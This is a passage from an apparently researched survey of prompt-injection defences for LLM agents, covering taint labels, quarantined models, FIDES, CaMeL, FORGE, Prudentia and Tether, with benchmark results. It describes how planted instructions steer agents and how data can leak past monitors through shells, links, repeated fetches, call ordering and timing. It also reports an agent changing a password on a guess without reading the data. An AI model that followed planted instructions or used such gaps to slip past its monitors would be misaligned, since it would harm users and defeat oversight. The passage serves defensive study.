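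FIDES also keeps a running label for the planning model's context. Call this label *c*. In a basic planner, which adds every tool result to the conversation, a new message with label ℓ changes it to

c ⊔ ℓ.

This is how label creep starts. FIDES avoids it by checking each tool result before the planning model sees it:

1. If ℓ ⊑ c, the result would not make the context's label more restrictive, so FIDES shows it to the planning model.
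2. If not, FIDES stores the result in a variable together with its label and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The context's label stays the same.
3. If the result has several fields with different labels, FIDES applies the test to each of them. The planning model may see who sent an email while the subject and body stay hidden.
4. When the planning model uses a variable's name as an argument in a tool call, FIDES fills in the stored value and its label.
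5. The policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments. FIDES makes the call only if they satisfy the policy.

Step 4 lets a trusted call take an untrusted argument, such as the body of a message. A basic planner cannot keep the call separate from the untrusted argument because it generates the call and all its arguments in the same context.

In FIDES, the planning model can use a variable's contents in two ways. It can send a question and the variable to a quarantined model, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the combined label of the context and everything the quarantined model read. Or it can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into its own context and raises the context's label accordingly. After it inspects an untrusted email, the policy engine treats every later call as untrusted, so the agent loses some of its capabilities. CaMeL's planning model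 cannot inspect variables.

*SPIDES* (2026) applies the same design to agents that operate a web browser, where the authorised readers of private information are websites instead of people. When the agent inspects a variable, websites not authorised to receive the variable's contents can no longer receive information from the agent's context.

### The two policies

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies, both of which use the labels on the proposed call:

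- **Consequential actions.** This is the version of the strict taint rule described earlier, which requires the choice of tool and every argument to be trusted. A developer can relax it for particular arguments.
- **Confidentiality.** The agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them are among the people *S* who may read it, so that R ⊆ S.

The confidentiality policy does not prevent an attacker from making the agent send a message. It ensures only that the recipients learn nothing they were not already allowed to read. An organisation can combine the two policies strictly, by requiring every outbound message to satisfy both, or loosely, by requiring it to satisfy at least one:

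| Did the decision come from a trusted context? | May all the recipients read the data? | Strict combination | Loose combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | Block | Allow |
| No | Yes | Block | Allow |
| No | No | Block | Block |

The loose combination resembles the toxic-flow rule but uses a list of readers instead of a single mark for confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, apply this combination to tools that send data out, and *SPIDES* applies it to browsers. The second row covers deliberate releases, such as the contract sent to an outside lawyer.

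In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied a weaker version of the first policy to the tool that sends money. This version checks the decision to call the tool but ignores the labels on the arguments. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the quarantined model extracts the account number, the weaker version would allow the payment even if an attacker had written the number, while the full policy would block it. For outgoing messages, they made the confidentiality policy stricter by also blocking any message that contained an untrusted link, since links can carry data out.

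The policies are necessary even when FIDES hides untrusted text, because the planning model can choose to inspect it. Costa and colleagues ran one type of attack from the AgentDojo benchmark against agents using GPT-4o and reviewed the results by hand. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, they found that no real injections succeeded against either.

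### Summarising three emails

Another example from Costa and colleagues shows the difference between the two planners. A user asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague as a message. Suppose the policy allows only the message body to be untrusted.

| Step | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | The emails enter the context, which becomes untrusted | FIDES stores the emails as `emails`, and the context stays trusted |
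| Write the summary | The planning model writes it | The quarantined model writes it, and FIDES stores it as `summary` |
| Send the message | The planning model requests the message in an untrusted context, so the policy engine blocks it | The planning model requests the message in a trusted context, with `summary` as the body, so the policy engine allows it |

Variables alone would not be enough, because without a quarantined model, the planning model would have to inspect the emails to summarise them. The policy engine would then block the message, as it does for the basic planner.

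An instruction planted in one of the emails reaches only the quarantined model. It may lead to a false or empty summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add another step.

The confidentiality policy needs a list of readers for each email, which Costa and colleagues infer from the sender and recipients. Suppose the user and Ann can read the first email, the user and Ben the second, and the user, Ann and Ben the third. Only the user is on all three lists, so only the user is authorised to read the summary, and sending it to Ann would fail the policy. The strict combination would block the message, while the loose one would allow it because the user asked the agent to send it to her.

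This design makes the routing rule automatic. In a basic planner, someone has to make sure that each untrusted document goes to the quarantined model first. FIDES withholds the raw text from the planning model unless that model requests it, so the planning model can't summarise the text itself by mistake. If it doesn't use the quarantined model, it has no summary to send, and the task fails without a leak. A developer who adds a new source of untrusted text has to label it correctly but doesn't have to write any routing code. If the developer mislabels the source as trusted, FIDES will show its text to the planning model.

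*APPA* (2026) proposes a similar form of isolation for existing agents that use a single model. It creates an isolated branch of the conversation when the agent needs one, rather than keeping two models permanently apart. Isolating a branch does not undo any actions the agent has already taken in the outside world while working in that branch.

### Answers that carry little information

The summary task needs the same three steps whatever the emails contain. Other tasks do not. If the user asks the agent to look through the emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting, the planning model has to find out whether there is a request. FIDES can do this without showing it the emails:

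1. The agent reads the emails, and FIDES stores them in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any of the emails requests a meeting, and requires a yes-or-no answer.
3. The planning model inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants, which FIDES stores in another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool and passes the details by name.

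Costa and colleagues propose enforcing the format in step 2 with *constrained decoding*, in which software prevents the quarantined model from producing text that does not fit it. Even if the model follows an instruction in one of the emails, it can only return yes or no.

An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three. Free text has no such limit. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, which lets a policy accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer in a consequential action but refuse untrusted free text. Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the context contains untrusted data after step 3. They think a single yes or no is unlikely to work as a prompt injection. They left constrained decoding out of the version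 they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so those tests do not show how well it works.

The limit applies to each answer separately, but twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities. A policy that endorses single answers should therefore also limit how many the agent can collect.

A single bit can also be enough to cause harm. In one FIDES example, the user asks the agent to check a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The quarantined model returns "yes", and the agent books the room. A hotel owner who planted text in a review would need to influence only that one answer. Endorsing an answer is therefore reasonable if software has checked it against a fixed list and the user could accept the result of every answer on the list. Sorting emails into folders usually meets this condition, but deciding whether to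 pay an invoice does not, because one of the two permitted answers is what the attacker wants.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents whose planning models could receive whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text from an untrusted source. They compared each agent with an undefended version, using GPT-4o for the first two and GPT-5.2 for the third.

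| Agent | What the planning model learned from the untrusted text | Attack success, undefended and defended | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Typical scores for the reviews' support and relevance | 31.7% and 0% | 21.8% and 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | Suggested times from a list of fixed slots | 63.0% and 0% | 90.0% and 91.0% |
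| Fixing software bugs | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 98.9% and 0% | 68.3% and 45.0% |

The first two agents needed only a score or a time slot, so they lost nothing. A bug report is harder to reduce to numbers, since much of the useful information is in the explanation. Jacob and colleagues tried to recover some of it by having a planner write three repair plans without seeing the report. A quarantined model that had read the report then chose one and returned only its number.

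The zeros follow from the design, because the attacks were instructions and no free text could reach the planning model. Jacob and colleagues did not try to prevent an attacker from supplying false information. A dishonest reviewer can still give a good product a 0, but the shopping agent reduces the effect by using the median score. If four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9, adding a 0 leaves the median at 8 but lowers the average from 8 to 6.4. This protection fails if the attacker writes most of the reviews.

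Jacob and colleagues allow numbers because a number cannot express an instruction. But numbers are less safe than yes-or-no answers because they can carry more information, and a long enough number can encode a sentence. Jacob and colleagues limit list length to prevent this kind of encoding, and a cautious developer would also limit the size of each number, as the shopping agent does with its scores from 0 to 10.

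### Asking a person to endorse the data

Some tasks require the planning model to read the whole text. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a variable before the planning model inspects it. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the context stays trusted and the agent can complete all ten items without asking again. Otherwise, inspecting the email makes the context untrusted, and the user has to approve ten separate calls.

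Prudentia also tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can avoid inspecting text when doing so would block a later step. Before inspecting a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can skip the endorsement if none of those calls is consequential.

Making one decision about an email is less tiring than making ten about actions, but a mistake matters more, because a user who overlooks a planted item in the list approves it along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users similarly release confidential data once for all later uses, because they think whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the recipient and situation.

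### What isolation does not prevent

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking of this kind can guarantee *explicit secrecy*: secret data never flows directly into anything public. Suppose two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public part.

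The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it does not cover leaks through the choice of sequence, which are implicit flows of the kind Denning described. Suppose an agent has to send five routine public notices and chooses their order after reading a confidential report. None of the notices contains anything from the report, but there are 120 possible orders, so someone who receives all five could learn up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information about it. To prevent this completely, FIDES would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

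Isolation does not correct false content, which is a more ordinary problem. A policy that refused every untrusted argument would also refuse an honest summary of the three emails. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless, so a misleading summary can still reach them. Costa and colleagues suggest blocking such a summary or displaying its label beside it.

The hardest tasks for these designs are those whose next step depends on what the text says. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final reply would solve it whatever the data contained, and *data-dependent* otherwise. In AgentDojo, they classified 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of those using the messaging service Slack.

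Restricted answers help when the developer can list the possible next steps in advance, but not when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, as several of the banking tasks do. In those tasks, the legitimate instructions arrive in the same way as an attacker's would. By design, FIDES blocks the consequential steps unless somebody endorses the file. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports that 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept this limit. Their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

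A planning model that cannot see the data may also guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions but not the amounts or dates. The planning model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy engine allowed this because the context was still trusted. The benchmark counted the task as a success, but a harmless large payment could have triggered the same password change.

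### Proposed extensions to CaMeL

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose changes that would make CaMeL more suitable for companies. Their main proposals are:

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| CaMeL trusts the user's request, which may include text that an attacker tricked the user into pasting | Screen each request for suspicious links and wording |
| A summary can pass a planted instruction on to a person | Check the agent's output before anyone sees it |
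| A file that the user uploads may contain untrusted text | Tag every value from the file, and keep it out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception |
| The policies treat all untrusted input as equally risky | Use three tiers, with light checks on reading, confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks with extra approval for outbound actions |
| The number of repeated calls, the presence of errors or the time taken can reveal a secret | Limit or combine repeated calls, return errors as ordinary results, and make sensitive steps take a constant time |
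| Two models cost more time and money than one | Reuse plans for common requests, and read structured data with ordinary software |
| Each tool has its own policy code | Write the policies in a shared language such as Rego |
| Python programs are hard to analyse | Use a smaller language designed for formal proofs |

Screening requests and checking output would add detectors, the kind of defence that adaptive attackers defeated in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. These detectors may catch some attacks that CaMeL does not cover, but they offer no guarantee. The lowest tier also needs care, because reading can be an outbound action. For example, Tallam and Miller describe a program that leaks a secret number by fetching a web page that many times, so the number can be read from the website's log. They say that reusing plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary software cut costs and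 delays by up to half in internal tests, but they report no tests of the extended system against attacks.

The proposal for shared policies addresses a weakness that *SPA* (2026) describes more generally. Rules written separately for each tool can express limits that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but the protection then depends on every one of them being correct and complete, instead of on a single rule that applies everywhere.

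The case for a language designed for proofs has become stronger since then. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways in which secrets can leak through CaMeL's programs. In the first, a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL makes the variable's label more restrictive when the change happens but leaves it public when it doesn't, even though the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The second can occur when ordinary software restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

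Garby and colleagues also object to how FIDES endorses restricted answers. When a policy lets an untrusted value through because of its type, a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell whether somebody intended this or it was a leak. In their own language, LLMbda, endorsement is an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find in the program. For example, after the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, the program can check the answer and endorse it for use as the subject of a reply.

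An LLMbda program can copy the current conversation, clear the copy, have a model read untrusted text there and then discard the copy, so it doesn't need two permanently separate models. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that labels follow data through every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. A secret can still affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that an outsider is allowed to see. They also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secret data.

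In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. LLMbda's proofs cover only how the language handles labels, so a developer can still write a bad policy or endorse an answer that an attacker was able to choose.

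## How much useful work survives enforcement

Every design described so far blocks some legitimate work along with the attacks. The main reason to expect a large loss is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they cover most of what an agent does. The size of the loss depends on how precise the rules are and how much untrusted text the planning model reads.

### Label creep in a ten-step task

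Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a trade fair, naming the hotel, a colleague who is also going, and the manager who has to approve the cost. The agent reads the fair's untrusted web page at step 2 and opens a travel budget, the only sensitive item, at step 6. Both rules treat everything in the agent's context as a possible influence on what it does next.

| Step | Strict taint rule | Toxic-flow rule |
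|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a file of notes for the trip | Allows | Allows |
| 2. Read the fair's web page for the dates | Allows | Allows |
| 3. Save the dates in the notes | Allows | Allows |
| 4. Email the dates to the colleague | Blocks | Allows |
| 5. Book a room at the hotel | Blocks | Allows |
| 6. Open the confidential travel budget | Allows | Allows |
| 7. Draft a cost estimate | Allows | Allows |
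| 8. Email the estimate to the manager | Blocks | Allows |
| 9. Register the user with the fair's organiser | Blocks | Blocks |
| 10. Email the hotel about breakfast | Blocks | Blocks |

The strict taint rule blocks five of the eight steps that come after the agent reads the web page, and the toxic-flow rule blocks two. Both rules block the email about breakfast because the agent has read the web page and the budget, even though the email contains nothing from either. If the agent opened the budget at the start, the toxic-flow rule would also block the hotel booking.

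Routing avoids most of this. If a quarantined model extracts the dates and the planning model passes them on by name, the planning model's context stays trusted. All eight steps can then run, provided the policy allows a hotel booking to use dates from an untrusted page.

Enforcement disrupts longer tasks more because once the context is labeled untrusted, it stays that way. If each step independently has a 10% chance of bringing in untrusted data, the chance that the context is still clean is about 35% after 10 steps (0.9¹⁰) and about 4% after 30.

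### What AgentDojo measures

Most figures on this question come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. Its 97 user tasks include adding a colleague to the Slack channel with the fewest messages and booking a hotel if its rating is above 4.

For the attacked runs, the benchmark plants instructions in the data that the tools return, such as to book an expensive hotel or invite a stranger to the company's Slack. Pairing each user task with each attack in the same environment gives 949 combinations. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

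Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare two policies in FORGE. The first, from FIDES, limits consequential actions and who may receive confidential data. The second, which they call a provenance policy, checks where each part of an action came from. They ran all 97 harmless tasks and all 949 attacked ones five times with GPT-4o. In the runs below, the agent also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

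| Defence added to the repeated prompt | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 seconds |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 seconds |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 seconds |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 seconds |

The FIDES and provenance policies stop about the same share of attacks, since the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is within run-to-run variation. But the provenance policy lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. Without the repeated prompt, the agent completed 79.0% of harmless tasks with no defense, 32.2% under the FIDES policy, and 57.3% under the provenance policy.

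The tool filter preserves more useful work than either policy. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use. This adds little overhead, but an attack that needs only those tools can still succeed.

Few of the remaining attacks were failures of enforcement. In one Slack task, the benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the calls, even when FORGE blocks all of them. Without those cases, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. In all the other successful attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, which FORGE did not check.

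Refused calls account for most of the lost work. The FIDES policy refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed its task in only 10 of those. In the other 198 runs, the agent completed its task about 76% of the time, not far below its score with no policy. The provenance policy refused a call in 151 runs, and the agent still completed its task in 36 of them.

### Why the provenance policy allows more

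Suppose the user asks for a summary of a vendor's document and gives a colleague's email address. Once the agent has read the document, the FIDES policy refuses to let it send the email. The provenance policy checks where the address came from. In plain terms, the rule is:

```
block an action if
    it sends data somewhere,
    its context is tainted, and
    at least one of its destinations is not anchored
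```

An address is anchored if it appears in the user's request or in a list the operator maintains. The colleague's address is in the request, so the agent can send the email even from a tainted context. An address that appears only in the vendor's document is not anchored, so FORGE blocks emails to it.

Other rules cover actions such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking. They require that the user asked for that kind of effect and chose the target. The target is harder to check when the user describes it without naming it, as in a request to delete the largest file. The policy then finds the largest file in the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice. It also blocks the deletion if any listing in the context shows a different largest file. Otherwise, an agent that reread the listing after deleting the largest file could delete the next largest too.

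In the trip example, the policy would probably allow all five steps that the strict rule blocks, because the user named the hotel and the people and asked for the bookings. It would help less if the user had asked for "somewhere cheap nearby". *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) points out that users typically leave details for the agent to fill in. It also reports that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a document says. In those cases, a policy based on the user's request has the least information for deciding which actions to allow.

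The extra permissions also create risks. If the user asks the agent to reply to the vendor, the vendor's address is anchored, so the destination rule alone would not stop a planted instruction from getting a confidential file attached to the reply. An organisation would need a separate confidentiality rule to prevent this.

The policy also needs a suitable rule for each kind of choice. In one of AgentDojo's travel tasks, the user asks for the highest-rated hotel under a price limit, but the policy has no rule for comparing hotels. In three attacked runs without the repeated prompt, the agent booked the most expensive hotel, and FORGE allowed it. Someone has to anticipate such cases, and *SPA* warns about this dependence on individually written rules.

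### What FIDES achieves with its own agent

The 33.2% in FORGE's comparison is not a fair measure of FIDES as a whole. In an appendix, Palumbo and colleagues describe the FIDES policy as two rules applied to AgentDojo's built-in agent. They don't mention the variables that FIDES uses to hide untrusted text, or its quarantined model. Without these, the context becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads anything from outside.

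Costa and colleagues tested the complete system. The table below shows the shares of harmless tasks completed. The basic planner is an ordinary agent that reads every tool result.

| Environment | Basic planner, no policy, GPT-4o | Basic planner with policy, GPT-4o | FIDES with policy, GPT-4o | FIDES with policy, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
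| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes more tasks than the basic planner under the same policy, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. These are differences between averages like those in the last row. With o1, the basic planner averaged 44.4% under the policy.

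Travel is the exception. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves, so the policy doesn't lower the basic planner's score. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, for example by confusing their names. With o1, most of that loss disappeared. With the policy switched off, FIDES on o1 scored only 6.3 points below the basic planner, so hiding the data has a fairly small effect on a capable model's score.

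A better model can recover only part of the remaining loss. Costa and colleagues expect FIDES with a perfect model to complete all the data-independent tasks. These make up nearly all the tasks in the workspace and travel environments, but only about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. With o1, FIDES was already close to these limits in banking and Slack, although some of its successes were lucky guesses. The four limits average about 75%, and exceeding that would usually require someone to endorse the data or approve an action.

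### Which figures can be compared

The basic planner with a policy that Costa and colleagues tested is the closest match to FORGE's test of the FIDES policy. It averaged 41.9%, compared with 32.2% in FORGE without the repeated prompt. One possible reason for the gap is that Costa and colleagues let an agent send emails and messages from an untrusted context if every recipient was allowed to read the contents.

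The complete FIDES system scores about 52% with GPT-4o when the four environments are weighted by their number of tasks. The provenance policy scores 57.3% without the repeated prompt. Because these results come from separate experiments with different labels and rules, the gap is too small to show which approach preserves more work. The 29-point gap in FORGE's own comparison shows only that the provenance policy does much better when the agent hides nothing.

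Results vary even without a defence. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates results for an earlier version of GPT-4o on 76 of the tasks. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time with no defence, compared with 25.2% in FORGE's runs, and 25.4% of the time with the repeated prompt, compared with 14.1% in FORGE's. The same recalculation shows that defences other than enforced rules can also reduce useful work. A classifier that screened tool results for injections reduced attack success to 7.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%.

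CaMeL writes its whole program before reading any data. Two recent papers report how many tasks it completes, and both propose rival systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, while an undefended agent completed 46.7%.

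Both results fit CaMeL's known difficulty with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. But the reruns may understate what CaMeL can do. The ActGuard test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may also have struggled to write the programs, and the AgentDojo rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original papers on CaMeL and FIDES, put the loss from systems of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

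### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and newer models change both sides of the comparison. *RATION* (2026), whose main AgentDojo tests use GPT-4.1, notes that GPT-5.4 has an attack success rate near zero on at least one benchmark without any defence. If a model resists nearly all the attacks in a test, a taint rule can add little protection there, but it still blocks harmless actions. The rule's value then depends on attacks outside the test, including those adapted to the model.

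Newer models may also lose less work under enforcement. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's average by about 11 points, while the unprotected planner's average hardly changed.

The most detailed results with recent models concern business rules, not taint. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When FORGE enforced the company's rules on matters such as cancellations, refunds and baggage, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on 50 airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on 114 retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost about a point.

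Enforcement can help here because breaking the company's rules often means getting the task wrong. If the agent tries to cancel a booking that isn't eligible, FORGE blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, so the agent can correct itself. A taint rule has no such benefit in a harmless run, because the action it blocks may be what the user wanted. These results show that current models can work well under an outside monitor, but not how much useful work a taint rule would prevent.

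### Labels that follow influence

One remedy for label creep is to give an output only the labels of the inputs that mattered in producing it, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2025) do in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Their system looks for a smaller set of inputs that would have led to a similar output and drops the labels of the rest. In the trip example, the email about breakfast would probably read the same without the web page, so it could lose the untrusted label.

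The approach has two versions. One retrieves relevant inputs and puts only those into the prompt, while the other uses a language model that bases its predictions on the most similar stored examples. In more than 85% of cases in tests with an agent, the approach did better than asking a model to predict the right label.

*Sightline* (2026) tests the same kind of remedy on AgentDojo, using an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The remedy removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the text that caused them, and a policy that required trusted inputs blocked every one of these calls.

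Estimated labels give up certainty because they can be too lenient, while cautious labels can err only by being too strict. An attacker could look for text that steers the agent without being detected as an influence, and tests with fixed attacks would not show how often this works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. A policy using these labels would need a threshold for how much influence to allow.

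### Endorsement and fresh contexts

If the user endorses the fair's web page at step 2, the context stays trusted and the strict rule blocks none of the later steps, but any planted instruction that the user overlooks becomes trusted too. Costa and colleagues mention an automatic version, in which a document becomes trusted once it passes an injection detector. This saves the user time, but the guarantee then depends on a detector that an attacker might fool. They warn against weakening the guarantee too much this way.

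Another option is to use a fresh context for part of the task, but this helps only with work that doesn't depend on the untrusted data. A separate agent could register the user with the fair's organiser without any taint, because it needs nothing from the web page. An agent booking the hotel would still be tainted, because it needs the dates from that page.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied lost utility by simulating groups of agents that share a task. The simulation uses no language model; it generates random tasks, marks some tool calls as sensitive and tracks the labels as agents pass results to each other. Each agent keeps every label it receives. The researchers measured lost utility as the share of calls that carry the restrictive label.

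With five agents, the avoidable part of the loss grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 calls. It was greatest when agents had to communicate through others, because the agents in between picked up labels from data they didn't need. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, sending everything through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the loss compared with direct communication.

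Using more agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have n(n − 1)/2 connections, so 5 agents have 10 and 20 have 190. Even the best arrangement left many calls with the restrictive label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation counts labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it can't show how much work a real group of agents would lose.

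### Asking a person to approve

The remaining option is to ask the user whenever a rule would block an action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes what counts as a fair comparison. Benchmarks usually compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that acts without asking. But many products already ask before taking consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor, for example, can read on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. In a product like this, labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent has to ask only about calls that the policy would block.

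They measured this on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model:

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic planner with labels and a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, and completed 73.2% of tasks to FIDES's 75.7% when approvals were unlimited.

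By this measure, enforcement more than doubles the work an agent can do alone. The argument for enforcement is weaker for products that no longer prompt the user for approval, such as Claude Code in its default auto mode. The realistic alternative there is an agent that acts on its own while other models supervise it, so a taint rule would add interruptions.

On WASP, a browser-agent benchmark with planted instructions, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. With o3-mini, it completed 58.3% of runs on a simulated Reddit site, compared with 25.0% for the basic agent, which the planted text often distracted. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

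These counts assume that a person approves every legitimate call and stops every attack. People who see many requests may start to approve them without reading, a problem called confirmation fatigue. As evidence, Kolluri and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 and 2016, which predate this kind of agent, and they did not run their own test with users. Fewer requests could plausibly prevent some attacks, but their results don't show how many.

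Kolluri and colleagues recommend that approval requests show where the data came from and how it is labelled, because an attacker can influence the text of a proposed email but not its label. They also note that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. An agent that misunderstands a trusted instruction can still book the wrong hotel, and no taint rule will trigger an approval request.

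## Whether every outbound path is covered

A taint rule can block only actions that a monitor intercepts before they take effect. Intercepting every action, known as complete mediation, is fairly easy for an agent that can only read mail, search notes and send email, because a developer can list these functions and put one check in front of them all. It is much harder for an agent that can run any program, as coding agents usually can.

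### Named tools and a shell

An email function only sends email, and its arguments include the recipient and the text, so the dispatcher can identify a call as outbound and determine where the data would go.

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Every command reaches the dispatcher as a call to the same tool, even though a single command can read a confidential file and send a copy to a website. The text of the command may show none of this, because the command may only run a script that the agent wrote earlier.

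If the developer lists the shell as an internal tool, the agent can send data out through it. If the developer treats every command as outbound, the strict taint rule will stop a coding agent from running its own tests once it has read a web page. Searching commands for suspicious words helps little, because many different commands have the same effect.

FORGE's guarantee has the same limit, because it covers only the actions FORGE intercepts. The agent's final reply is another possible outbound path, and Palumbo and colleagues left it unchecked in the AgentDojo tests. A reply that only the user reads may do little harm, but a customer service agent's reply goes to an outsider.

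### How Tether checks a command

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for agents with a shell, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026. Tether doesn't try to predict what a command will do from its text. It runs the command in isolation and checks the effects before making them permanent:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the computer's file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go into the layer.
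2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to another computer. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. The policy engine checks each action and updates the labels on the files and on the agent's context.
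5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

A command may need the response to a network request before it can continue, so the policy engine has to decide whether to forward each held request based on the actions recorded up to that point. If a later action in the same command breaks a rule, Tether can still discard the file changes, but it can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

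The labels combine as they do in FIDES. Write *c* for the label of the agent's context and σ(f) for the label of file *f*. The main updates are:

- If the agent reads *f*, its context label becomes c ⊔ σ(f).
- If the agent writes something from its context to *f*, the file's label becomes σ(f) ⊔ c.
- If a command copies *f* to *g*, then *g* takes the label σ(f), joined with the label of the folder that contains *g*.

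Copying a file leaves *c* unchanged because the file's contents have not entered the model's context. In this respect, files work like variables in FIDES.

System calls don't show what a program did with the data it read. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether therefore treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. If the script prints anything, Tether treats the output as possibly containing data from every file the script has read, and raises the context's label accordingly.

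### The same upload, allowed and then blocked

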